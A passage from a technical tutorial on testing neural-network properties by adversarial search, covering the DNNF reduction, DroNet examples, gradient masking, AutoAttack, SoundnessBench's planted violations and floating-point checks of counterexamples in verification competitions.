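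The theorem assumes that the conditions on the inputs and outputs are combinations of linear inequalities. Boxes, limits on the sum of changes and comparisons between scores qualify, but a Euclidean ball doesn't because its surface is curved. The theorem doesn't limit how nonlinear the network can be.

The other assumption concerns strict inequalities. The condition "steering below −5 degrees" excludes −5 itself, but s would be zero there. The reduction therefore replaces −5 with the largest number below it that the computer can represent, about −5.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. There is no largest real number below −5, so with strict inequalities the theorem applies to the network as a computer runs it.

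### Steering a drone

DroNet is a network that steers a small drone. From a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image, it predicts a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. Shriver and colleagues' example property is that the drone shouldn't turn sharply when the way ahead is clear. Formally, for every image, if P ≤ 0.1, then S is between −5 and 5 degrees.

The negation says that some image has P ≤ 0.1 and either S < −5 or S > 5. In disjunctive normal form this gives two alternatives, and so two problems. The front layer changes nothing here because pixel values already lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out the tiny adjustment for strict inequalities, the scores for an image with P = 0.3 and S = −2 are:

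| Problem | Score s | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5 | ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5) | 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 |
| P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5 | ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S) | 0.2 + 7.0 = 7.2 |

In the first problem, steering accounts for 94% of the score, mostly because degrees are small units. Suppose a change to the image turns the drone one degree further left but raises the collision probability by 0.2. The score falls by 0.8, so the search accepts the change. After three such changes, S is −5, P is 0.9 and the score is 0.8. The search now has to lower the probability from 0.9, which is harder than lowering it from 0.3 and may undo the steering.

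In practice the tool uses different units. Its PyPI page shows the same property with steering in radians and the collision output before conversion to a probability. The limit of 0.1 then becomes ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197, and 5 degrees becomes 0.0873. For the same image, the first problem's score is now 1.350 + 0.052, and the collision term makes up 96% of it. The change that lowered the score by 0.8 in the earlier units would raise it by about 0.8 in these, so the search would reject it. PGD still found a violation in 0.7 seconds in the page's example run.

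The choice of units doesn't affect the theorem, because s is zero at the same inputs whatever the units. A tester can therefore rescale the inequalities before building the last layers. Dividing each inequality by its limit, 0.1 for the first and 5 for the second, makes the two terms 2.0 and 0.6.

Large scores also stall attacks that use cross-entropy, because its gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once s exceeds about 17. If the property allowed 20 degrees of steering instead of 5, a search that measured steering in degrees would start with a score of at least 20 on any image where the drone flies straight, so it couldn't move. Measuring in radians avoids this, because 20 degrees is only 0.35 radians.

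Engineers who test physical control systems call this difficulty the scale problem. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) give the example of speed in kilometres per hour and engine revolutions per minute, where one quantity can mask the other. They address the problem with a bandit algorithm rather than by rescaling. The algorithm divides attempts among options according to how well each has performed, and they reward it for the search's progress. In their experiments the results stayed stable when the scales changed, but DNNF has no such mechanism.

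### Comparing two networks

To test a differential property, the reduction first joins the two networks into one with two parallel paths. The property then becomes a condition on the combined outputs, and the remaining steps are the same as before.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are equivalent in the first sense if their outputs never differ by more than a set amount, and in the second if they always choose the same class. Checking the first kind is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as the general verification problem for ReLU networks.

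Suppose an engineer simplifies the small network by deleting the unit h2, so that y1 = h1. The two versions of y1 then differ by h2, which can reach 2ε. At ε = 0.4, they differ by up to 0.8, but both networks predict class 0 everywhere in the box. At ε = 0.6, the input (0.6, −0.6) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.2, so the original network predicts class 1 and the simplified one predicts class 0.

The number of problems depends on the definition. Limiting the difference between the two networks' outputs gives two problems per output, one for each direction, so ten outputs give 20 problems. Requiring the same class gives one problem for each ordered pair of different classes, so ten classes give 90. Each of these 90 problems has 18 inequalities, nine to make the first network choose one class and nine to make the second choose another.

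### Which properties fit

Shriver and colleagues checked the reduction against 17 existing benchmarks for verifiers. The algorithm covers all the properties in 16 of them, and the published version of DNNF handled 13 fully and two partly. But most of the benchmarks consist mainly of local robustness properties, which attacks could already test.

The exception was a benchmark for adaptive cruise control with a temporal property, which concerns a sequence of moments instead of a single input and output. The network's command changes the car's speed, which changes the network's next input, so a violation may appear only after many steps. Shriver and colleagues suggest that future work could unroll the system by chaining together a copy of the network and a model of the car for each time step. The reduction could handle the resulting large network if the conditions are linear.

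*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a different method, which trains a network on data from the physical system and then uses DNNF to attack a reachability property of that network. Any counterexample still has to be tried on the physical system, because the network may predict the system's behaviour wrongly.

### The 2021 experiments

The study compared six falsifiers with several verifiers, giving each run up to one hour, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Five of the falsifiers were gradient attacks: L-BFGS, FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (repeated FGSM steps from a fixed start) and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary. The sixth, TensorFuzz, mutates inputs at random. Only PGD starts from random points, so Shriver and colleagues restarted it until it succeeded or ran out of time, and ran each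 of the other attacks once. The verifiers were Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify, along with ReluDiff for differential properties.

The table gives the results for three of the five benchmarks. Neurify-DAVE contains 50 reachability properties for each of two networks that steer a car. The MNIST properties require that, for every possible image, a digit classifier's scores for two classes are closer to each other than to the score of a third class. The DroNet benchmark has ten properties like the one above.

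| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify-DAVE | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | none (could not run) | 10 |

The 82 violations on Neurify-DAVE include all 33 that the verifiers found. Neurify found all 33 on the smaller network, which has about 10,000 neurons. On the larger network, which has about 83,000 neurons, Neurify ran out of memory before finding any. The falsifiers' median time to find a violation barely changed, from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median was 16 seconds.

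The verifiers did better on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five inputs and 300 neurons each. Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers on these networks, but the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu but found no violations on Neurify-DAVE, probably because random mutations can't cover that network's 30,000 inputs.

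The fifth benchmark compared two image classifiers, one with about 62,000 neurons and the other with more than 588,000. None of the verifiers could run on it. PGD found the most violations, but the basic iterative method, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other method did. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation. Relying on one is risky. DeepFool, for example, found 44 violations on the smaller car network and none on the larger, perhaps because its default settings suited only the smaller one.

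These results are good evidence that the reduction lets ordinary attacks quickly find violations of many kinds of property. They are weaker evidence about verifiers, because the study counted only violations and ERAN, which is designed to prove properties, could not score. The falsifiers also left 18 Neurify-DAVE problems undecided.

The verifiers also dated from 2021, and some of their failures came from unsupported file formats and network types. They failed on DroNet because it contains residual blocks, in which a connection skips over some layers. Several current verifiers accept such networks, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express properties of two networks directly. The table therefore doesn't show how search compares with proof today.

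### What the DroNet violations look like

The DroNet properties cover every possible greyscale image, including images that no camera would take. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) ran PGD five times on each of the ten properties and found a violation every time, with images that looked like random noise. The paper's appendix lists the limits on how far the drone may turn, which widen from 5 degrees when the collision probability is at most 0.1 to 90 degrees when it is above 0.9. Noise could therefore make the network output a turn of more than 90 degrees, which violates the formula but is little evidence of how the drone flies.

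Toledo and colleagues then put an image generator in front of DroNet, much as the benchmark of slanted digits does with its classifier. They trained the generator on DroNet's training images and used PGD to search over the generator's 512 input numbers. With a variational autoencoder as the generator, PGD found 28 violations in 50 runs, covering six of the ten properties. With a generative adversarial network, it found nine violations covering two properties. The new counterexamples had recognisable features such as roads, trees and horizons.

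These results don't prove that the remaining properties hold for real images, but a tester trying to repair DroNet would learn more from the 28 violations than from the noise.

### One problem instead of many

Splitting a property into alternatives can produce a very large number of problems. Suppose an object detector draws ten boxes and the property requires at least one to be right. A counterexample must make all ten wrong. If each box can be wrong in two ways, disjunctive normal form lists 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and with thirty boxes it would list more than a billion.

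*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) had already described an encoding that avoids this. It adds layers that compute the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and", which leaves a single output that is positive when the property holds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that a verifier can then handle a property with several "or" clauses in one run. For DroNet the output is

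max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S)),

which is 3.0 for the image with P = 0.3 and S = −2. The number of added units grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. For a gradient search, this encoding has the same drawback as the minimum and maximum rules. Only S + 5 receives gradient here, so the search ignores the collision probability until S falls below −4.8.

Agate, Shriver's entry in the 2026 competition, also works with a single model. Ladner and colleagues describe its transformation as similar to DNNF's but with all the subproblems combined. To attempt a proof, Agate splits the input box into smaller boxes and bounds the merged model's output on each. This uses the theorem's other direction, which DNNF's attacks can't do.

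Agate came last of the 13 tools, but its ranking doesn't show that merging is a bad idea. The tool was an early version that couldn't read strict inequalities, and a late bug in the code that processes its counterexamples made some of them invalid. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

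## What a search that finds nothing tells you

If PGD finds no violation, either the property holds or the search missed one. For example, the search misses a violation in the small network's box at ε = 0.6 when it starts in the flat quarter. Most causes of a missed violation have symptoms that a tester can check for.

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are of little use for finding violations. A masked network looks robust even though the violations are still there. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of a defence, which is a change intended to make a network robust.

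### Flat regions and saturated losses

In a flat region the gradient is exactly zero, so a search that starts there never moves. A tester can detect this by counting the searches that end where they started. More random starts help if the flat region covers only part of the perturbation set.

Another remedy is to change the slope. PGD runs the network forwards to get the scores and backwards to get the gradient, and the two passes don't have to use the same function. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, but on the backward pass we can replace it with 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is never zero. At the small network's reference input, both units receive z = 0, so each slope is 0.5 and the gradient of y1 is (1, 0). PGD then reaches the violation at (0.6, 0) in four steps of 0.15, whereas ordinary PGD never leaves the reference input. Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation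 (BPDA).

A saturated loss, such as cross-entropy on a very confident network, produces a similar symptom. Croce and Hein tested a published defence on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate result. A tester who finds many zeros in the gradient should therefore rescale the scores or switch to the margin.

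### Parts that hide the gradient

Some networks process the input with a function that has no useful slope. Suppose the small network first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. Its output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. BPDA keeps the rounding on the forward pass and ignores it on the backward pass. From (0.12, 0.04), which rounds to (0.1, 0), the gradient of y1 is (2, 0). Three steps of 0.15 in that direction lead to (0.57, 0.04), which rounds to (0.6, 0) and violates the property.

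BPDA should keep the real function on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly wrong.

Random parts cause a different problem. If a network adds random noise to its input, the gradient at one point changes from run to run. Near the small network's reference input, a single run might give a gradient for y1 of (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (2, 0). Averaging over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation, cancels the slopes in x2 at the reference input and leaves a positive slope in x1. The tester also has to decide how often an input must fail to count as a violation, since a random network may pass on one run and fail on another with the same input.

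Some defences run a long optimisation loop on each input, for example to replace an image with the nearest one that a generator can produce. Gradients through so many steps tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues search over the generator's input z instead of the image. The loop leaves the generator's own images unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through it.

A gradient can also exist everywhere and still mislead. *k*-winners-take-all, a defence that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values survive, so the scores jump. The effect resembles a margin of

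0.5 − x + 0.01·sin(200x),

which falls as x grows but has small ripples. At a third of all points the slope is positive, so gradient descent moves left, away from the violations. Comparing the margin at two points 0.1 apart gives a slope between −1.2 and −0.8 everywhere, which always points the right way. Searches that compare scores instead of computing gradients can therefore succeed on functions like this.

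### Too few steps or starts

If a search's budget is too small, the search will find more violations when the budget grows. To check for this, the tester can double the number of starts, then the number of steps, and count the violations again.

But more steps don't always make a stronger search. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached. A loss that has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the worst input, and it is worth trying a different step size before concluding that the search has converged. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each defence needed.

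### Defences that looked robust

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were presented as resisting attackers who know the whole network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The techniques above completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last.

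The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it, and noted that its designers had already run all the tests for them that Athalye's group recommends.

Almost no defence papers in 2017 tested against adaptive attacks, those designed for the particular defence, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and still circumvented all of them. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

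Another common fault was a loss that didn't measure success. In the small network, for example, the score of the correct class, y0, is always 1, so lowering y0 instead of the margin can't guide even a perfect optimiser towards a violation. A tester can guard against this by taking a known violation, perhaps from a larger ε, and checking that its loss is better than the loss at inputs that satisfy the property.

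This history is a good reason to distrust a search that finds nothing on a network with an unusual defence. It is weaker evidence about ordinary ReLU networks, because many of these defences had parts that interfered with gradients.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could run a strong test without tuning it for each network. It combines four attacks with fixed settings.

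| Attack | How it searches | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | gradient steps away from the correct class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | gradient steps towards one rival class, with a rescaled margin | 100 steps for each of 9 rivals |
| FAB | gradient steps towards the nearest class boundary | 100 steps for each of 9 rivals |
| Square Attack | random changes to square patches, without gradients | 5,000 evaluations |

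Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't describe it as the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it too. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. It also cites a 2019 checklist for evaluating robustness whose requirements include adaptive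 attacks. A fixed set of attacks can't meet that requirement, so a tester still has to design an attack for an unusual network.

Running all four of AutoAttack's attacks takes a lot of computation. *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore screens networks first, using a measure of convergence, a quick robustness score and the gap between attacks with and without gradients. Screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, and the whole process is five to six times faster. The quick score ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82. If there are no ties, they agree on which network is more robust in about 91% of pairs. The score is useful for choosing which networks to examine, but testing a particular property still requires the full search.

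One of AutoAttack's attacks, targeted Auto-PGD, also can't be used unchanged on some properties. Its loss divides by a quantity that includes the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it needs at least four classes. The classifiers that DNNF builds have only two scores, so a tester has to leave this attack out or replace its loss with the plain margin.

### Four checks on a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients. The following checks use them, together with the test for too small a budget.

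| Check | Expected result | Likely cause of any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε | at least as many violations | the search gets stuck |
| Make ε very large | a violation every time | masked gradients or a bad loss |
| Double the number of starts | few or no new violations | too few starts |
| Run a search without gradients | no violations that PGD missed | masked gradients |

Raising ε can't remove a violation, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. With a single property, the tester has no count of violations to compare, but can record the lowest margin found at each ε. On the small network, a good search finds lowest margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the lowest margin hardly changes as ε grows, the search may not be exploring the added perturbations.

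The test with a large ε works only if a violation exists. If the small network's sensors can report only values between −0.4 and 0.4, no violation exists at any ε, and a search that finds none gives the correct result. A safer version uses a valid input that the network puts in a different class from the reference input, such as another image from the test set. Setting ε to the distance between the two inputs guarantees that a violation exists.

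*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for reading paper ballots that failed this test. At ε = 255/255 every pixel can take any value, so accuracy under attack should be 0%. On a network called ResNet-20, none of the repeated-step attacks with cross-entropy reached 0%, and one left accuracy at 16%. The single-step FGSM did reach 0% on one version of the network. A repeated-step attack should do at least as well as a single step, so this is another sign that the repeated-step attacks got stuck.

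A tester can search without gradients by running Square Attack or drawing 100,000 random points. Random sampling is normally so much weaker than PGD that even one violation that sampling finds and PGD misses suggests a problem with the gradients.

### Very small violating regions

A violating region can be so small that all four checks give the expected results. We can add one to the small network by changing y1 to h1 + h2 + 1100·t, where

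t = ReLU(x1 + 0.301) − 2·ReLU(x1 + 0.3) + ReLU(x1 + 0.299).

The value of t is zero except in a strip 0.002 wide around x1 = −0.3, where it rises to 0.001. At (−0.3, 0), y1 is now 1.1, so the property no longer holds at ε = 0.4.

Outside the strip, the scores and gradients are the same as before. The strip covers 0.25% of the box, so there is a 78% chance that 100 random starts all miss it. Even a start inside the strip usually fails, because a step of 0.04 moves the search out of it. If there were ten inputs and the region were equally narrow in each, it would fill about 10⁻²⁶ of the box.

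More starting points and smaller steps help gradient search find a violation only if the region of violating inputs isn't too small. To rule out violations in smaller regions, the tester needs a method that covers the whole perturbation set.

### SoundnessBench

Small violating regions also make it hard to test verifiers. If a verifier reports a proof and no search finds a violation, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers held, and the organisers later found these results unsound. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues report a similar case on this benchmark. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, proved 123. No tool found a violation, which is unsurprising because the benchmark's designers had removed images on which PGD succeeded.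 The results can't show whether ACT's other 77 proofs are correct.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by planting violations in the networks they trained. They generated random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 numbers and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. For half of these inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the perturbation set, with ε = 0.2 or 0.5, and trained the network to misclassify it.

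The training loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the average over the planted points of

max(0, score of the right class − score of the wrong class + 0.01).

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so minimizing it does not widen the lead further. Cross-entropy would keep widening the lead, which would make the planted violation easier for attacks to find.

The second part is adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches around every reference input, and the network is then trained to correctly classify the points PGD found. This training conflicts with the first part, and correcting one point often undoes the correction of another. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the points from the latest 300 rounds and trained on all of them together.

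Both techniques helped preserve the hidden violations. On four versions of one architecture, using cross-entropy for the first part left an average of at most 1.2 hidden violations out of 10, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the margin. Keeping only the latest round's points, as in ordinary adversarial training, left none.

They trained 26 networks with nine architectures and planted ten violations in each. They then attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradients per property. They kept the 206 of 260 properties for which no attack found a violation.

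The long PGD runs are a stronger test than AutoAttack. The networks have only two classes, so AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD can't have run with its published loss.

Zhou and colleagues found that the planted points in two networks lie an average of 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input. The first network has 25 inputs, and the input box is 1 wide in each dimension. If the region violating the property were a cube extending 0.00026 from its center in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box.

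### The bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 false properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Any proof had to be wrong.

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to ten false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their means. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap. In these networks they do. The library's developers have fixed the bug.
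- The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, on a network with the tanh activation and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, though neither supported the vision transformers.

A verifier that passes this test can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking their computed bounds. The benchmark exposed the error only after they shrank the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network.

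### How often does a failed search miss a violation?

SoundnessBench proves that a property can be false even when five million gradient evaluations found no violation. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues trained the networks specifically to defeat PGD and discarded the violations that attacks found. The networks are also tiny and were trained on random labels. The result matters most when a network's supplier might want to hide a violation in it.

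The 2026 competition gives some idea of how PGD performs on other networks, because the tool SuperSimple starts with a PGD search. For the first three benchmarks in the table, we know whether each property holds, either because of how the benchmark was built or because other tools settled it. The last row is a newer version of SoundnessBench, for which the table counts the violations that α,β-CROWN found.

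| Benchmark | Properties | Known violations | Found by SuperSimple | Violation exists when SuperSimple found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 0 of 418 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 186 | 47 | 38 | 9 of 148 (6%) |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100 | 50 | 34 | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| SoundnessBench 2026 | 60 | at least 45 | 0 | at least 45 of 60 (75%) |

The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark accept only inputs of 0 or 1. Finding a violation means solving a logic puzzle, and small changes to the inputs give little guidance, though nobody built the benchmark to deceive PGD. SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers on it, so not all of the 66 cases were searches that simply found nothing.

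The safeNLP networks had been trained to resist PGD, yet PGD still found every violation. Ordinary adversarial training also failed to hide planted violations. Together, these results suggest that training a network against PGD doesn't usually make PGD useless as a test. But the error rate varies too much between benchmarks for a tester to assume it will be the same for a new kind of network.

The search's settings also affect what it finds. On the new SoundnessBench, SuperSimple found no violations, while n2v, which also searches with PGD, found 14. Vibecheck, which combines several methods of proof and search, found 39.

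### What a tester can claim

After a failed search, a tester can claim that a specific search found no violation of a specific property. The tester should report the perturbation set, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and starts, and the results of the four checks with that claim. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* points out that robustness figures are particularly sensitive to such settings.

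The claim should also state the distance measure. *Auto-ART* found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between results for a single distance measure and the worst case over several.

Accuracy under attack on a test set is an upper limit on the share of images that are robust. If PGD leaves 50% of images correctly classified, at most 50% are robust, and a better search might lower that figure. Searches at several values of ε likewise give only an upper limit on the maximum allowable disturbance. Suppose a search on the small network finds a violation at ε = 0.6 but none at 0.55. The tester can conclude that the nearest violation is at most 0.6 away, but not that it is more than 0.55 away. The nearest violation for this network is 0.5 away, so the search at 0.55 missed it.

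If 100 independent random starts all fail to find a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of starting points lead this search to one. This bound on the search's success rate does not show that the property holds, because the bound would also be true of the small network with the narrow strip, where the property is false.

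## Checking that a reported violation is real

When a search finds a violation, the violation is only known to occur in the program that ran the search. The deployed system may run the same weights in a different program, which can compute different scores for the same input. A tester therefore has to check that the violation also occurs in the deployed system before anyone acts on it.

### Why two programs can disagree

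Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. The most common format for neural networks, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

The small network can violate the property in float32 at an input that satisfies it in exact arithmetic. One such input is x1 = 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵, about 0.49999997, and x2 = 0.25, both of which float32 stores exactly. In exact arithmetic, y1 = 2·x1, or about 0.99999994, so class 0 wins by about 0.00000006. In float32, x1 + x2 rounds up to 0.75, and adding h2 gives a sum that rounds up to 1, so the scores tie and the property is violated. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits and needs no rounding here, so the input satisfies the property. The input also satisfies it in a float32 program that simplifies y1 to 2·x1.

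The order of operations matters too. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In float64, working from left to right gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first gives 2020. A layer may add thousands of products, and libraries choose the order for speed. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing the same image network in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. The rounding errors usually differed between them, and the Winograd algorithm, a fast GPU method, had larger errors than the others.

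Rounding can also break a property that is obvious from the formula. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in float32 it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 as x goes from 15 to about 15.000003.

Converting a network between file formats can also introduce differences. People often train a network in PyTorch and export it to ONNX for a verifier, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that each conversion can change what the network computes. An ONNX file also leaves many details of the arithmetic unspecified, so two programs can follow the same file and compute different scores.

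### Checking the input

Rounding can easily put a counterexample outside the perturbation set, as with (0.6, 0) at ε = 0.6. Float32 can't represent 0.6 exactly. The nearest value is about 0.600000024, so a search that projects onto the edge of the box in float32 returns a point just outside it. The next float32 value down, about 0.599999964, is inside the box and still gives a clear violation. This often happens with PGD because its sign steps push inputs to the edges.

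Jia and Rinard calculate the limits for each pixel before they search, so that rounding can't put a pixel more than ε from its reference value x̂ᵢ. They start near x̂ᵢ ± ε and move each limit inwards, one representable number at a time, until its distance from x̂ᵢ is at most ε in both float32 and float64. They check both formats because the verifier they tested uses float64 internally.

The tester can also check the constraints with exact fractions, since every finite floating-point number is a fraction. For Euclidean distance, comparing the squared distance with ε² avoids rounding a square root.

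If the deployed system reads ordinary image files, the tester also has to convert the input to whole-number pixels, which can remove the violation. Suppose the small network's inputs come in steps of 1/255 and ε is 0.501. Over the real numbers, every point with x1 between 0.5 and 0.501 is a violation. But the largest value x1 can take within ε is then 127/255, or about 0.498, where y1 is 0.996, so no input that the system can receive violates the property.

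Rounding to the nearest step can also move the input outside the box. If ε is 0.01, a pixel may change by up to 2.55 steps, which rounds to 3 and exceeds the limit. The tester should therefore round towards the reference input and then run the network again. If the violation disappears, a search over images with whole-number pixel values may still find another one.

### Running the network again

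The whole check has five steps:

1. Save the input in the format that the deployed system receives, and load it again.
2. Test every input constraint exactly, with no tolerance.
3. Run the deployed network on the input, with the same file, library, settings and type of processor.
4. Use the new scores to test the original postcondition, including any strict inequalities.
5. Record the input, the scores, the number format, the processor, and the versions of the network and the software.

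The fourth step should not use any scores the search tool reported. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some tools' counterexample files omitted the outputs or listed ones that differed from the organisers' own. The organisers therefore discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

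A tool can also corrupt a valid counterexample after finding it. Ladner and colleagues list 955 of Agate's 2026 results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, partly because of a bug in its counterexample code.

A reported violation is real for a deployed system if the deployed network breaks the property at the reported input, even if exact arithmetic would give a different answer. Otherwise, the report is a false alarm for that system. The tied input above is a real violation for a float32 program that adds in that order.

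A tester can avoid most borderline cases by continuing the search after the margin reaches zero. In the earlier PGD run on the small network at ε = 0.6, the third step gave a margin of −0.1, about a million times the rounding error in magnitude.

### The competition's 2026 rule

In earlier years, the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes the verification problem because it enlarges the set of permitted inputs.

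On the small network at ε = 0.49995, the smallest margin is 0.0001 and the property holds. If the rules allowed inputs up to 0.0001 outside their limits, they would allow (0.5, 0), where the scores are tied. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the constraints exactly. Before classifying each result, they ran the submitted input in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, with ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type the tool's team had chosen.

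| Input constraints | Recomputed outputs | Classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| met exactly | meet the query's conditions exactly | correct | full points, and refutes other tools' proofs |
| met exactly | miss the conditions by at most 0.0001 | correct with tolerance | full points, but refutes nothing |
| not met | any | incorrect | penalty |

The middle row protects tools that find a real violation very close to the boundary, where the reference program might compute slightly different scores. It also gives points to some wrong answers. At ε = 0.49998 the small network's property holds, but the input (0.49997, 0) has a margin of only 0.00006. A tool that submitted this input as a violation would earn full points, and so would a tool that proved the property. The rule's main benefit is that such an input can no longer overturn a correct proof.

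Whether a tolerance of 0.0001 is suitable also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing both of the small network's scores by 10,000 changes none of its answers, but it reduces the margin to at most 0.0001 at every input, so even the reference input would count as a violation with tolerance. A tester who uses this rule should choose a tolerance that suits the scale of the network's scores.

The rule doesn't settle every borderline case, because the reference program rounds too. Suppose ε is exactly 0.5 − 2⁻²⁵ and a tool submits the tied input. If the reference program adds in the order described above, it computes a tie and the counterexample counts as fully correct, even though it would refute a proof that is valid for real numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can change with the details of the arithmetic. Fixing the software versions makes the verdicts reproducible,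 but another program might give different verdicts.

### Proofs that fail on the running network

That example also shows that a proof over real numbers may not hold when a computer runs the network. Jia and Rinard looked for such failures in MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. From each dataset, they took 32 images on which MIPVerify had proved the network robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it, found a point in the image's perturbation set with a margin close to the minimum, and made tiny random changes to that point.

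Jia and Rinard tested 320 cases across the five PyTorch implementations. In 82, they found an image that the running network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The Winograd implementation accounted for 32 of the 82. Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved the images to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so these numbers don't measure how often proofs fail on ordinary images.

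Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its conservative bounds left some room for rounding error. They could still make it wrongly certify robustness by designing the network themselves.

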